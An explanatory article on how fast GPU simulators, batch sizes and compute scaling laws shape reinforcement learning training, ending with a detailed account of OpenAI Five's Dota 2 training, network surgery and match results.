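# Fast simulators and the scaling of reinforcement learning: compute budgets, training time and performance

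## What a reinforcement learning run spends its compute on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a road with other cars) and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward, which often takes millions or billions of actions. Physical robots and cars cannot perform that many quickly or safely, so most of the practice happens in a simulator.

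For years the simulator was the slow part of a reinforcement learning run. That changed with simulators written for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that apply one operation to thousands of numbers at once. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports that walking and object-handling tasks that once took days of training on several machines now take minutes or hours on a single GPU. How much a faster simulator helps depends on what else the run has to do.

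### The training loop

A reinforcement learning run repeats a short cycle. The simulator produces an observation, such as a robot's joint angles or the image on a game's screen. A neural network called the policy takes the observation as input and outputs an action. Running the network this way is called inference. The simulator then advances the world by a moment and returns a reward and the next observation. One pass through this cycle is an environment step, or transition, and researchers count practice in these steps. Some instead count frames, the ticks or screen images of a game, which are easy to confuse with steps. An agent that acts on every fourth frame gets through a billion frames in 250 million steps.

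After a certain number of steps, a learning algorithm works out from the rewards which actions were better or worse than expected, and updates the network's parameters to make the better ones more likely. With fast simulators, this algorithm is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. PPO runs N copies of the environment side by side for T steps each, and the resulting N × T steps form the rollout batch. The algorithm goes over this batch several times in smaller pieces (minibatches), discards it, and collects a new one with the updated policy.

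PPO also limits how far each round of updates can move the policy. For every action in the batch, it computes the ratio between the action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. Once that ratio has moved about 20% in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no more improvement. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with the 20% limit averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39.

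PPO is an on-policy method, meaning it learns only from experience the current policy has just gathered. Off-policy methods store older experience and learn from it repeatedly, so they need fewer new steps but usually do more learning updates per step.

In self-play, the agent's opponents or teammates are copies of itself, so they improve as it does. Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in a simulator and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers often vary the simulated physics at random during training so that the policy does not come to depend on details the simulator gets wrong.

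### The time one step takes

If the stages of the loop take turns, as they do in standard PPO, their times add up:

time per step = simulation + policy inference + learning

Throughput, in steps per second, is one divided by that sum. At 2,000 steps per second, a billion steps take 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. At one million steps per second, they take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Slow simulators are still in use, such as *R2D-RL* (2026), an environment for simulated robot football. It peaks at about 436 steps per second with random players and no learning, and a billion steps at that rate would take nearly four weeks.

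Now suppose that only the simulator speeds up, from 2,000 steps per second to a million, while inference and learning together take 1.4 microseconds per step, as *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) measured for a small policy on one GPU. With the slow simulator, inference and learning add only 23 minutes to a billion-step run of 5.8 days. With the fast one, the run takes 40 minutes, 23 of them for inference and learning, so even an infinitely fast simulator could save only the other 17 minutes.

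This pattern is Amdahl's law. If simulation takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, the whole run becomes 1 / (1 − s + s/k) times faster, and never more than 1 / (1 − s) times. The law applies to every stage. *rl-triton* (2026) describes a much faster GPU routine for the part of the PPO update that assigns credit to past actions. With a large network, that part had taken about 2.2% of the update time, so the whole update became only 1.02 times faster. With a small network, it had taken 10–15%, and the update became 1.11 to 1.16 times faster.

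### How a batched simulator works

In the older arrangement, each copy of the simulated world runs as a separate program on an ordinary processor (CPU). At every step, observations travel to the GPU, where the policy runs, and actions travel back. A batched simulator removes this traffic by keeping the state of all the copies in GPU memory, where the policy can read its observations directly. The state is stored as long arrays, with one entry per copy for each position, speed or score, and a fixed series of array operations advances every copy together by one step. Liang, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2018), in *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, put hundreds of robots into one GPU simulation but still listed this "zero-copy" hand-over as future work. It is now a common design feature.

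It is difficult to keep all the copies doing the same thing at once, and a GPU is efficient only when it runs identical instructions across the whole array. The environment that He and Liu used simulates video streaming. At each step the agent picks the picture quality for the next four seconds of video, and the simulator works out how long the download takes on a recorded network connection. The CPU version steps through the recording until enough bytes have arrived, which takes a different number of iterations in each copy. For the GPU version, He and Liu computed in advance how many bytes each connection delivers up to each moment, so the simulator can find the end of the download with a search that always takes the same number of iterations. When some copies finish an episode (one complete attempt at the task), the simulator computes a restart for all of them and keeps it only where it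 is needed. This wastes some arithmetic but lets every copy run the same instructions. The GPU version loses no accuracy. When four hand-written controllers played the same 200 episodes on both simulators in each of three scenarios, every score matched.

With few copies, the GPU version is far slower than the CPU. Each array operation is a program that the GPU must launch, and launching takes the same time for one copy as for thousands. In the streaming simulator, one step takes about 3.4 milliseconds for anything up to 65,536 copies. A single copy therefore runs at 285 steps per second on the GPU, against 172,000 on one CPU core. The GPU needs about a thousand copies to match that core and 16,384 to match all 48 threads of the CPU. At 262,144 copies it reaches 49 million steps per second, nearly 12 times the full CPU.

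Other simulators have the same fixed overhead. According to the documentation of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine for robotics, one of its GPU versions, MJX-JAX, can be ten times slower than the CPU original on a single scene, but a newer version, MJX-Warp, removes this weakness. A GPU can also be slower when simulating many scenes at once. In the same documentation, MJX-JAX simulates a humanoid robot at 950,000 steps per second on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, while a 64-core CPU reaches 1.8 million.

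Complex physics also lowers the maximum speed. *CRESSim-Neo*, a simulator for surgical robots (Ou, Naheen and colleagues, 2026), reached 2.03 million steps per second on a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, but only 8,860 when the robot had to push a soft object. For most of the more computationally demanding tasks, training ran nearly as fast as the simulator alone, so a faster simulator would shorten training almost in proportion.

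### Two measured runs

He and Liu also timed each stage of PPO training in the streaming environment. They ran 4,096 copies of the environment and kept the policy and the learning on the GPU, changing only where the simulator ran.

| | Simulator on one CPU process | Simulator on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps per second | 88,586 | 401,060 |
| Simulation, share of time | 87.4% | 44.5% |
| Policy inference | 2.8% | 10.4% |
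| PPO update | 9.3% | 43.7% |
| Other | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Simulation became about nine times faster per step and training as a whole 4.5 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. The PPO update took about 1.1 microseconds per step in both columns, and its share of the total grew only because the other parts took less time. No simulator could make this run more than about eight times faster than it was with the single CPU process.

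That comparison somewhat favors the GPU, because running 4,096 copies suits it. In a separate test, He and Liu measured how long training took to reach a given quality of streaming. With 4,096 copies, the GPU run took 2 minutes and the CPU run took 7.5, or 3.75 times as long. But a CPU run with only 256 copies took 2.25 minutes. For a small network on an easy task, then, a CPU simulator with a sensible number of copies was almost as fast.

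The second run trains an agent in *Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026), a simplified version of the factory-building game Factorio. The agent moves around a small grid, mines ore and crafts machines, and has 2,000 ticks to build and place a rocket. The simulator and the policy, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, both run on the GPU. Training with PPO for a billion steps, about 500,000 episodes, took roughly 8 minutes on an A100 and 84 minutes on a 6 GB RTX 3050 laptop GPU. Those times correspond to around 2.1 million and 200,000 steps per second, including learning. The original game runs at about 60 ticks per second, so a single copy would need more than six months for the same number of steps.

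The agents did not solve the task, even though each step took little compute. Their average score levelled off at 17.7 of 25 possible achievements after about 1.5 billion steps, although Beurskens and colleagues continued training to 10 billion. No run built a working factory. A hand-written script collects all 25 achievements. Such plateaus also appear in much longer runs.

### When simulation and learning overlap

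The time per step is the sum of the three times only when the stages run one after another. If the CPU simulates while the GPU learns, the time per step is closer to the longer of the two. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-training system built on this idea and compares it with GPU-based simulators on a single workstation. With PPO, whose learner has to wait for fresh experience, the two designs took about the same time, roughly 109 minutes with the CPU simulator and 111 to 121 with the GPU one. With algorithms that can learn from slightly old or stored experience, UniLab finished 3 to 10 times faster.

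Some of that gap may come from tuning, since the rival systems ran with their own public settings. But when Jia and colleagues attached their scheduling software to a GPU simulator, each training cycle got longer because simulation and learning competed for the same chip. It seems that a fast simulator does not have to run on the GPU, at least for robots that do not learn from camera images, the only kind they tested.

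### Three ways to count the cost

Wall-clock time is how long a run takes, which is the number of steps the agent needs divided by throughput. Sample efficiency is how few steps the agent needs to reach a given performance. Compute is the amount of arithmetic, counted in FLOPs (single operations on decimal numbers). A run that spreads over ten GPUs and finishes in a tenth of the time uses the same compute.

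Training time and the number of environment steps can change independently. *EnvPool* (2022), a fast engine for running environments on CPUs, cut one PPO run from 200 minutes to about 73 without changing sample efficiency. Running more parallel copies of the environment often shortens training but uses more steps. In *Group Policy Gradient* (2025), agents with more copies did better after the same number of updates but generally worse after the same number of steps. Whether the extra steps matter depends on how much compute each step takes. The best size for the policy network also depends on this, and there is a formula for it.

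### Why a larger rollout batch gives a steadier update

Each step in the rollout batch gives a rough estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. A single estimate is mostly noise, partly because the environment is random and partly because it is hard to tell which of many earlier actions led to a reward. Averaging cancels much of this noise, and if the B steps in a batch are independent, the average has 1/B the variance of a single estimate. A more reliable direction allows a larger change per update.

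Enlarging the batch helps little once the noise in the gradient estimate is small compared with the gradient itself. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) defines a noise scale, roughly the variance of single-sample gradient estimates divided by the squared length of the true gradient. An update with batch size B makes about 1 / (1 + noise scale / B) of the progress of a noise-free update. That is 9% for a batch a tenth the size of the noise scale, 50% for one equal to it and 91% for one ten times larger, so the last step takes ten times the experience for 1.8 times the progress. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, but in the paper's experiments the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten on tasks from image recognition to Atari games. The noise scale tends to be larger for harder tasks, and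 OpenAI used batches of more than a million steps to train its Dota 2 agents.

Fast simulators make huge batches easy to collect, but larger batches leave fewer updates within a fixed budget of steps. With 4,096 copies and 96 steps from each, as in the streaming experiments, a billion steps allow about 2,500 rounds of updates. With a million copies, they allow about ten. The steps also may not be independent. If all copies start an episode at the same moment, they pass through the same stage of the task together, and the batch is less varied than its size suggests. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary PPO stopped getting faster beyond about 1,024 copies on a block-stacking task. When the copies started at different times, training time kept falling past 6,000 copies.

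## How the price of a simulator changes the best use of a budget

A fixed compute budget can be spent on a larger policy network or on more environment steps. A larger network usually learns more from each step, but each step takes more compute. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) fitted a formula for this trade-off to training runs on several games, then added the simulator's compute to the formula.

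### Measuring performance in compute

Researchers usually measure an agent by its average score per episode, which need not rise steadily with skill. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, the agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 does not take much more. A graph of score against compute therefore climbs unevenly because of the scoring rules, and no simple formula fits it.

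Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with a quantity they call intrinsic performance. They trained a family of networks that differed only in size and recorded how much compute each one needed to reach each score. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute any network in the family needs to reach the same average score. Suppose an agent averages 12 points after training with 3 × 10^15 FLOPs, and the most efficient network in the family needs only 10^15 FLOPs to reach that average. The agent's intrinsic performance is then 10^15 FLOPs.

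Measuring agents by intrinsic performance instead of score changes the scale but not their ranking. A run that uses the best network size for its budget has, by definition, an intrinsic performance equal to the compute it used. However, intrinsic performance cannot be used to forecast scores higher than any the family has reached.

Part of the regularity follows from the definition, but Hilton and colleagues found similar results with more conventional measures in two games. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, they used the ratio of failures to successes. In Dota 2 they used TrueSkill, a rating based on match results. The same formula roughly fitted both, although the Dota 2 results deviated from it at high ratings.

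### The power law

Let N be the number of parameters in the network, E the number of environment steps and I the intrinsic performance. The formula is

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^a + (E_c / E)^b

The constants N_c, E_c, a and b are positive and differ between environments, and 1/β = 1/a + 1/b. The left side gets smaller as performance improves, so it measures shortfall. The first term on the right is the shortfall from a small network, and the second is the shortfall from limited experience.

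With unlimited experience, the second term disappears and only the network's size limits the agent's performance, so a plateau can mean that the network is too small. If the network is unlimited instead, experience is the limit. For the hard version of StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues extrapolated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest one in about half the steps, so a bigger network could save at most about half the experience there.

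If running the simulator takes no compute, training compute is proportional to N × E. In the Dota 2 experiments, choosing an action and learning from it took 8 FLOPs per parameter per environment step. The image-processing networks for StarPilot needed about 2,100 FLOPs, because they apply the same parameters at many points of the image and are trained on the same data several times.

### Adding the simulator to the bill

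Now suppose that each simulated step costs as much as running and training a network with N_e parameters for one step. The total cost becomes

C = (N + N_e) × E

and a budget C buys C / (N + N_e) steps.

To find the best N, consider making the network 1% larger. The size term of the shortfall falls by about a%. The price of a step goes up, but only the network's part of it, so the number of steps falls by a fraction N / (N + N_e) of 1%. The experience term rises by b times that amount. At the best size the two effects cancel:

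a × (N_c / N)^a = b × (E_c / E)^b × N / (N + N_e)

Replacing E with C / (N + N_e) gives the best N for any budget:

N^(1+a) = K × C^b × (N + N_e)^(1−b)

where K is a combination of the fitted constants. The simulator's price appears only in the last factor. If b is 1, that factor is 1 and the best network size does not depend on the simulator at all. If b is less than 1, a more expensive simulator calls for a larger network.

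For example, if N_c, E_c, a and b are all 1, the shortfall is 1/N + 1/E. With a budget of 10,000 in arbitrary units and a simulator that uses none of it, the best choice is N = 100 and E = 100, which gives a shortfall of 0.02. Halving one and doubling the other raises it to 0.025.

With N_e = 900, a step at N = 100 uses 1,000 units, so the budget allows only 10 steps. The shortfall rises to 0.11, nearly all of it from lack of experience. A network of size 100 is still best, as sizes 50 and 200 both give a shortfall of 0.115.

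The network should not grow, even though it now uses only a small part of the budget. Making it 1% larger reduces the number of steps by only a tenth of the percentage it did before. But the experience term is ten times larger, so each percent of steps lost does ten times as much harm. With b = 1, the two changes cancel exactly.

If a and b are both 1/2, the experience term grows only about 3.2-fold when steps become ten times scarcer, so extra parameters are worth adding. The best network size, N, rises to about 224, which leaves enough budget for 8.9 steps. The shortfall is then 0.402, only slightly below the 0.416 from keeping N at 100.

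The table repeats the calculation for simulators that need less compute, always with a compute budget of 10,000. Intrinsic performance here is the budget that would give the same result if the simulator used no compute.

| Simulator cost per step (N_e) | Best N and E, exponents 1 | Intrinsic performance | Best N and E, exponents 1/2 | Intrinsic performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 and 10 | 330 | 224 and 8.9 | 610 |
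| 100 | 100 and 50 | 4,440 | 132 and 43 | 4,870 |
| 10 | 100 and 91 | 9,070 | 105 and 87 | 9,090 |
| 0 | 100 and 100 | 10,000 | 100 and 100 | 10,000 |

A cheaper simulator mainly lets the agent gather more experience on the same budget. In the case with exponents of 1/2, it also makes a smaller network the better choice, which leaves room in the budget for still more steps. The first ninefold price cut improves performance a great deal, the next tenfold cut roughly doubles intrinsic performance, and making the simulator free after that adds about 10%. Amdahl's law applies here to performance, as it did earlier to speed.

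Real runs can be placed on the same scale if the budget is measured in time. In He and Liu's video-streaming experiment, simulating a step on one CPU process took about seven times as long as the network's computation for that step, so N_e was about 7N. Moving the simulator to the GPU reduced N_e to about 0.8N. The GPU run already had most of the benefit a faster simulator could provide, at least with that network.

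Hilton and colleagues conclude from their version of this calculation that it is usually inefficient to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment. With N_e = 900, as in the first example, doubling the network size from 9 to 18 reduces the number of steps the budget allows by 1% and cuts the shortfall from 0.20 to 0.15.

The exception is a very small budget. With exponents of 1, the best network is less than a tenth of N_e only when the budget is below 8,100, which is enough for about eight steps. At a budget of 810,000, the best network uses as much compute as the simulator. The rule is limited to training from scratch, since a network that starts with useful knowledge may not follow the same law.

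The calculation has weaker support than the power law it is based on. Hilton and colleagues fitted the law to data, but for the simulator they only assumed a hypothetical case in which it uses as much compute as a 100,000-parameter network. They did not train agents with simulators that use different amounts of compute. The calculation also assumes that the compute per step is fixed, whereas a batched simulator uses less per step as the number of copies grows.

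### Three kinds of environment

The runs behind the law come from three settings, all trained with PPO or a close relative of it.

The first is Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Hilton and colleagues used CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard version, with 200 million environment steps per run. They varied the network's width so that its parameter count ranged from 1/64 to 8 times the usual number, and varied its depth in separate runs.

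For the second, they used a one-against-one version of Dota 2, a battle game that teams of five normally play. The networks ranged from about 500 parameters to 134 million, and training lasted between 13.6 billion and 82.6 billion steps.

The third is a toy task in which the agent sees a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Each run lasted about 34 million steps, and because the runs took little compute, each setting was repeated 20 times.

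The power law fitted the results for Procgen, Dota 2 and MNIST once Hilton and colleagues left out the start of training (the first 2 billion steps in Dota 2, for example). If the simulator takes no compute, the best network size for a compute budget C is proportional to C^(b/(a+b)). The exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for Procgen, around 0.76 for Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for MNIST. With an exponent of 0.76, ten times the compute is best used to train a network 5.8 times larger for 1.7 times as many steps. With an exponent of 0.4, the network should be 2.5 times larger and train for 4 times as many steps.

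The most careful measurement for language models gives an exponent of about 0.5. Hilton and colleagues raise the possibility that careful enough measurement would give about 0.5 in every domain, but they call their own evidence inconclusive. Other studies have not settled the question. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found 0.43 and 0.44 in two games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines self-play with search, on Connect Four and Pentago and found nearly the same exponents for both. The survey by Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, gives their exponent for the best network size as about 0.63.

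The exact values are uncertain, and Hilton and colleagues caution against drawing confident conclusions from them. The best learning rate changes with the length of a run, so ideally each budget would have its own runs. Hilton and colleagues instead measured results at several points along the same run, using a learning rate schedule that seemed to work for many budgets. Some of the larger networks were not trained long enough to reach the compute-efficient range, so the fit had to extrapolate. Each Dota 2 network was trained only once.

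The exponent b matters more for the effect of a simulator's price, and the uncertainty in its value matters less here because b was below 1 in nearly every fit. It was 0.35 to 0.60 in the Procgen runs that varied width, and about 0.57 in one of the Dota 2 fits. Two fits gave values slightly above 1: MNIST at its shortest horizon, and the fit for easy CoinRun that used the ratio of failures to successes. So an expensive simulator probably favours a larger network in most cases.

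### Why some tasks need far more practice

The constants N_c and E_c varied much more between environments than the exponents did. The MNIST task with immediate rewards and Dota 2 have similar exponents, but for a network of the same size, compute-efficient training takes around 2,000 times longer on Dota 2. In earlier measurements of models that generate text and images, 32-by-32-pixel images needed about 20 times as much training as language. Part of the variation between environments may arise because some networks do far more arithmetic per parameter than others, but Hilton and colleagues do not think this explains a gap as wide as the one between MNIST and Dota 2.

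Their proposed explanation is the horizon, the number of steps over which the algorithm looks for the consequences of an action. In the MNIST task an answer affects only its own reward, so they could lengthen the horizon artificially by making the algorithm also credit each reward to earlier answers, with a weight that decreased with distance. They varied the horizon h from 1 to 256. A longer horizon mixed more irrelevant rewards into the evaluation of each answer.

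For a simplified version of the learning algorithm, they derived that the variance of the gradient is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise that belongs to the task itself and Π scales the noise from crediting the wrong answers. At h = 1 the second part is zero. For long horizons the variance grows in a straight line with h. Since a batch c times larger cancels c times more variance, the number of steps needed should follow a straight line too, with a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon.

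Largely as predicted, the number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy in the experiment was close to a linear function of the horizon, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons the number even fell slightly as the horizon grew, which the paper attributes to imperfect settings. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, an online commentary on the paper, points out that the amount of practice needed grows less than proportionally with the horizon. It adds that rare rewards, which the toy task lacks, could push that amount back up. The task also leaves out exploration, because the agent's answers never affect which digit comes next. Extending the result to Dota 2 is therefore a plausible guess. The effect of horizon length matters beyond games because the biological anchors method of forecasting advanced AI uses a multiplier for it.

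A slow simulator reduces practice by a larger share when a task needs more practice. Such a task has a larger E_c in the formula, and its best network for a given budget is smaller. If E_c rises from 1 to 100 in the example with exponents of 1, the best use of a 10,000 budget with a simulator that takes no compute is a network of 10 and 1,000 steps. With N_e = 900, the best network size is still 10, but the budget allows only 11 steps. That is about 99% less practice, compared with 90% less for the original task.

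### Reusing experience when steps are expensive

An off-policy method has another way to spend compute, which is to make more learning updates on stored experience. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied this choice with a similar budget:

budget = compute + δ × environment steps

Here δ is the number of FLOPs counted for each simulator step. The paper sets δ to imitate running time, so its values give an idea of how much GPU simulation reduced the compute per step. It uses 10 billion FLOPs for the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks that usually runs on CPUs, and 10,000 for Isaac Gym, a GPU simulator. The experiments tested one to eight updates per step on the Control Suite, and between one update per 1,024 steps and one per 65,536 on Isaac Gym. These ranges reflect common practice as well as δ, and only one task came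 from Isaac Gym.

Extra updates per step have diminishing returns. According to the laws that Rybkin and colleagues fitted to the Control Suite tasks, going from one update per step to eight reduces the steps needed by about 28% but takes about 2.2 times the compute. That is worthwhile only if collecting steps uses a large share of the budget. If a simulator uses a millionth as much of the budget per step, collecting new experience makes more sense.

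Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, also varied the network size. They spent a larger compute budget on more updates, a larger network, or both, and counted the steps each option needed to reach the same performance. On average, increasing only the number of updates took 26% more steps than increasing both, and increasing only the network size took 11% more. The best mix differed from task to task, and on some tasks many mixes worked about equally well. They suggest starting with a larger network and a modest increase in updates, which fits the earlier finding that a larger network is usually the better choice when steps are slow to simulate.

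## Dota 2: ten months of training on a slow simulator

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a battle game whose one-against-one version was also used in runs for the scaling law. OpenAI had trained the program by self-play for ten months. The simulator was the commercial game itself, running on ordinary processors at about half its normal speed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the machines, compute and experiments behind the program, and shows what training on this scale took before fast simulators.

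### Why the game stayed on CPUs

Each of the five players on a team controls a character called a hero, and the first team to destroy the main building in the enemy's base wins. A match lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so a match came to about 20,000 environment steps. At each step the policy received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

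Valve, the game's publisher, had been adding to Dota 2's rules for over a decade, and the rules took up hundreds of thousands of lines of code. When OpenAI (2018) announced its first wins against amateur teams, it said that computing one frame took milliseconds, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine.

A GPU version of Dota 2 would have been a huge project. It would have meant rewriting the whole game as array operations and then matching Valve's updates, which came about every two weeks. The parallel copies would also have had to run identical instructions, even though heroes in different matches cast different spells and use different items at the same moment. A simplified version would have been easier to build, but an agent trained on it would have learned a different game from the one professionals play.

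Approximate copies work for other purposes. The system in *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (2026) rebuilds obstacle courses from the game platform Roblox in a GPU engine and runs about 8,000 copies at over 800,000 steps per second on one graphics card. There are now also simplified games similar to Dota, such as the five-against-five game from the open-source collection PufferLib that Softmax's *Derk's Gym* uses, with observations of only 510 bytes. Suarez (2025) reports in *PufferLib 2.0* that each of the collection's 12 purpose-built environments runs at a million steps per second.

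OpenAI's policy received the game state as numbers through Valve's bot API, because rendering the screen for every match would have taken thousands of GPUs.

### From the game to the optimiser

Between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs ran the matches. Each match ran at about half real time, because at that speed the machines could run slightly more than twice as many matches in parallel. The current policy played against itself in 80% of matches and against older versions in the rest, so that it would not lose its ability to beat earlier strategies.

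The CPUs sent each observation to a separate pool of 500 to 1,440 GPUs, which ran the policy on about 60 observations at a time and returned the actions. The policy was a network of about 159 million parameters, most of them in a single recurrent layer, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Five copies of the network controlled the five heroes. The game ran on to the next observation while the GPUs processed the current one, so each action came one step late. This kept both the CPUs and the GPUs busy and gave the agent an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds, close to a typical human's 250.

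Every 256 steps, about a minute of real time, the CPUs sent the new experience to a third pool, the optimisers, which consisted of 480 to 1,536 GPUs. Each optimiser stored this experience in a buffer and drew 120 random pieces of 16 steps for every gradient update. With 1,536 GPUs, one update used 2.9 million steps. After 32 updates, the optimisers published a new version of the policy, and the GPUs that chose the actions fetched it.

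### Years of play and the bill

OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play. The run lasted ten calendar months, but excluding restarts and returns to earlier versions leaves 180 days of training, or 250 years of play per day. At 7.5 steps per second of play, the total is more than 10 trillion steps, or roughly 685,000 per second of training. Each of OpenAI's CPUs contributed only about four to nine steps per second. Training on the small factory game Factoriax runs at about three times OpenAI's overall rate on a single GPU, though with a tiny network.

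By the day of the championship match, the run's optimisers had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOPs. This total covers only the optimisers, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. The GPUs that chose actions accounted for another 30%, the CPUs that ran the game for 30%, and everything else for 10%.

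A simulator that cost nothing to run would therefore have cut the bill by less than a third. The game was slow, but the network was so large that running and training it cost about twice as much as the game. This fits Hilton and colleagues' conclusion that a network should not be much cheaper to run than its environment. It also means OpenAI could make up for the slow game by adding CPUs, as long as the learning algorithm could use the extra experience.

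### How much speed more machines bought

Berner and colleagues tested this in smaller runs, because full-size runs took too much compute to repeat. The baseline used 6,400 CPUs, 128 GPUs and a batch of 122,880 steps, and each test covered about the first week of training. They compared agents by TrueSkill rating. A random player rates 0, a simple hand-written bot about 105, and the version that beat the champions 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of the time.

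With eight times as many machines and a batch eight times as large, the agent needed about 2.5 times fewer policy versions to reach a rating of 175, so it used about 3.2 times as much compute. From this, Berner and colleagues estimate that a result they reached in two months at the larger scale would have taken five months at the smaller scale.

Larger batches may speed up training more later in a run, since they helped more at higher ratings and 175 is still early. McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale of at least 10 million for the five-against-five game, well above the largest batch OpenAI used. In that range, doubling the batch should almost double the training speed. Their formula gives a noise scale of only about 270,000 for the week-long tests. Part of the difference is probably real, since the noise scale grows as an agent improves. Part may come from the learning rate,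 which OpenAI did not adjust for each batch size. Nobody measured how batch size affects training time over a full run.

Reusing experience hurt training. PPO usually goes over each batch several times, which is appealing when the game is slow. The team tested reuse by cutting the number of machines that produced experience while keeping the optimisers the same, so that the optimisers used each step more often on average. Using the data two or three times could double the training time. With an eighth of the usual experience, the optimisers used each step about six times, and the agent seemed to stall below a rating of 75, worse than the hand-written bot. Some of the damage may come from less varied data, because fewer machines also play fewer matches at once.

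Halving the machines that produce experience would have cut the hourly bill by about 30%, but if training then took twice as long, the whole run would have cost 40% more. OpenAI aimed to use each step about once. Doubling the supply of experience gave slightly better results, although the optimisers then left much of it unused. The optimisers drew their data at random, so at an average of one use per step they used some steps twice and others never, and a larger supply made repeats rarer. PPO at this scale could not make up for fewer steps with extra updates, as the off-policy methods in the previous section can.

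Training on old data did similar harm. In an early design, each machine played a whole match, which can take up to two hours, before sending any experience. By then the policy had gone through thousands of updates, and gradients computed from the old experience were often useless or destructive. When the team later delayed data on purpose, a lag of about eight policy versions, or a few minutes, slowed training significantly. The final system kept the lag to one version at most by sending experience in short pieces.

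Waiting for perfectly fresh data slowed training even more. Berner and colleagues compared the usual system with one whose optimisers used only data from the current policy, and used it at most once. Both needed about the same number of updates to reach a rating of 150, but the usual system got there nearly three times faster.

### Surgery

The game changed over the ten months of training as Valve released new versions and the team added heroes, items and observations. In August 2018 the team also doubled the width of the recurrent layer, which increased the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. A change like this usually means restarting with an untrained network. The team instead used a procedure it called surgery to carry the trained parameters over to the new network, and did so more than twenty times.

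The new network should choose the same actions as the old one immediately after the change. For example, the team might add three timers to the observation. The first layer multiplies every input by a set of weights, so setting the timers' weights to zero leaves its output unchanged. If the timers are useful, training moves those weights away from zero.

Adding units inside the network works in a similar way. The new units get random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so they don't affect the next layer at first. The incoming weights have to be random because identical units would receive identical updates and stay identical. Setting the outgoing weights to zero doesn't work for the recurrent layer, which feeds its output back into itself. There the team used small random weights, made as large as possible without noticeably lowering the agent's rating.

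The team tried to introduce new rules and actions gradually, raising the share of training matches that used them from none to all. The team learned the value of this from "buyback", an action that returns a dead hero to the game at once. When the network abruptly took over buyback from a hand-written rule, it used the action badly. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to matches in which everyone misused buyback, and its skill dropped sharply.

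Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated the process of identifying which parameters to copy. In a test that added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played the champions, their method carried over 98.68% of the parameters and took 38 seconds to match them on an ordinary computer. Removing parts of a network was harder, so the team kept obsolete inputs and set them to constant values.

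### The rerun from scratch

To check what surgery had saved, the team trained a second agent from scratch between 18 May and 12 July 2019, using the final version of the game and the network. This run, called Rerun, used 51,200 CPUs and 1,024 GPUs and took 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total. Its batch size and number of updates imply roughly two trillion steps.

If each of twenty major changes had required a new two-month run, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10. The twenty runs would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. Berner and colleagues call their comparison naive, since the team would have made fewer changes if each had required a new run. Early restarts would also have needed less training, because they would have had a weaker agent to match.

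Surgery reduced the agent's final performance, though. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. Some of Rerun's advantage came from better settings that the team had learned from the first run, so surgery does not account for all of the fivefold difference in compute. The method makes most sense when the task keeps changing and a restart takes months. Starting again is easier when a run takes minutes, as in Factoriax.

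### Results against people

| Date | Opponent | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two professional teams at The International | 0 | 2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
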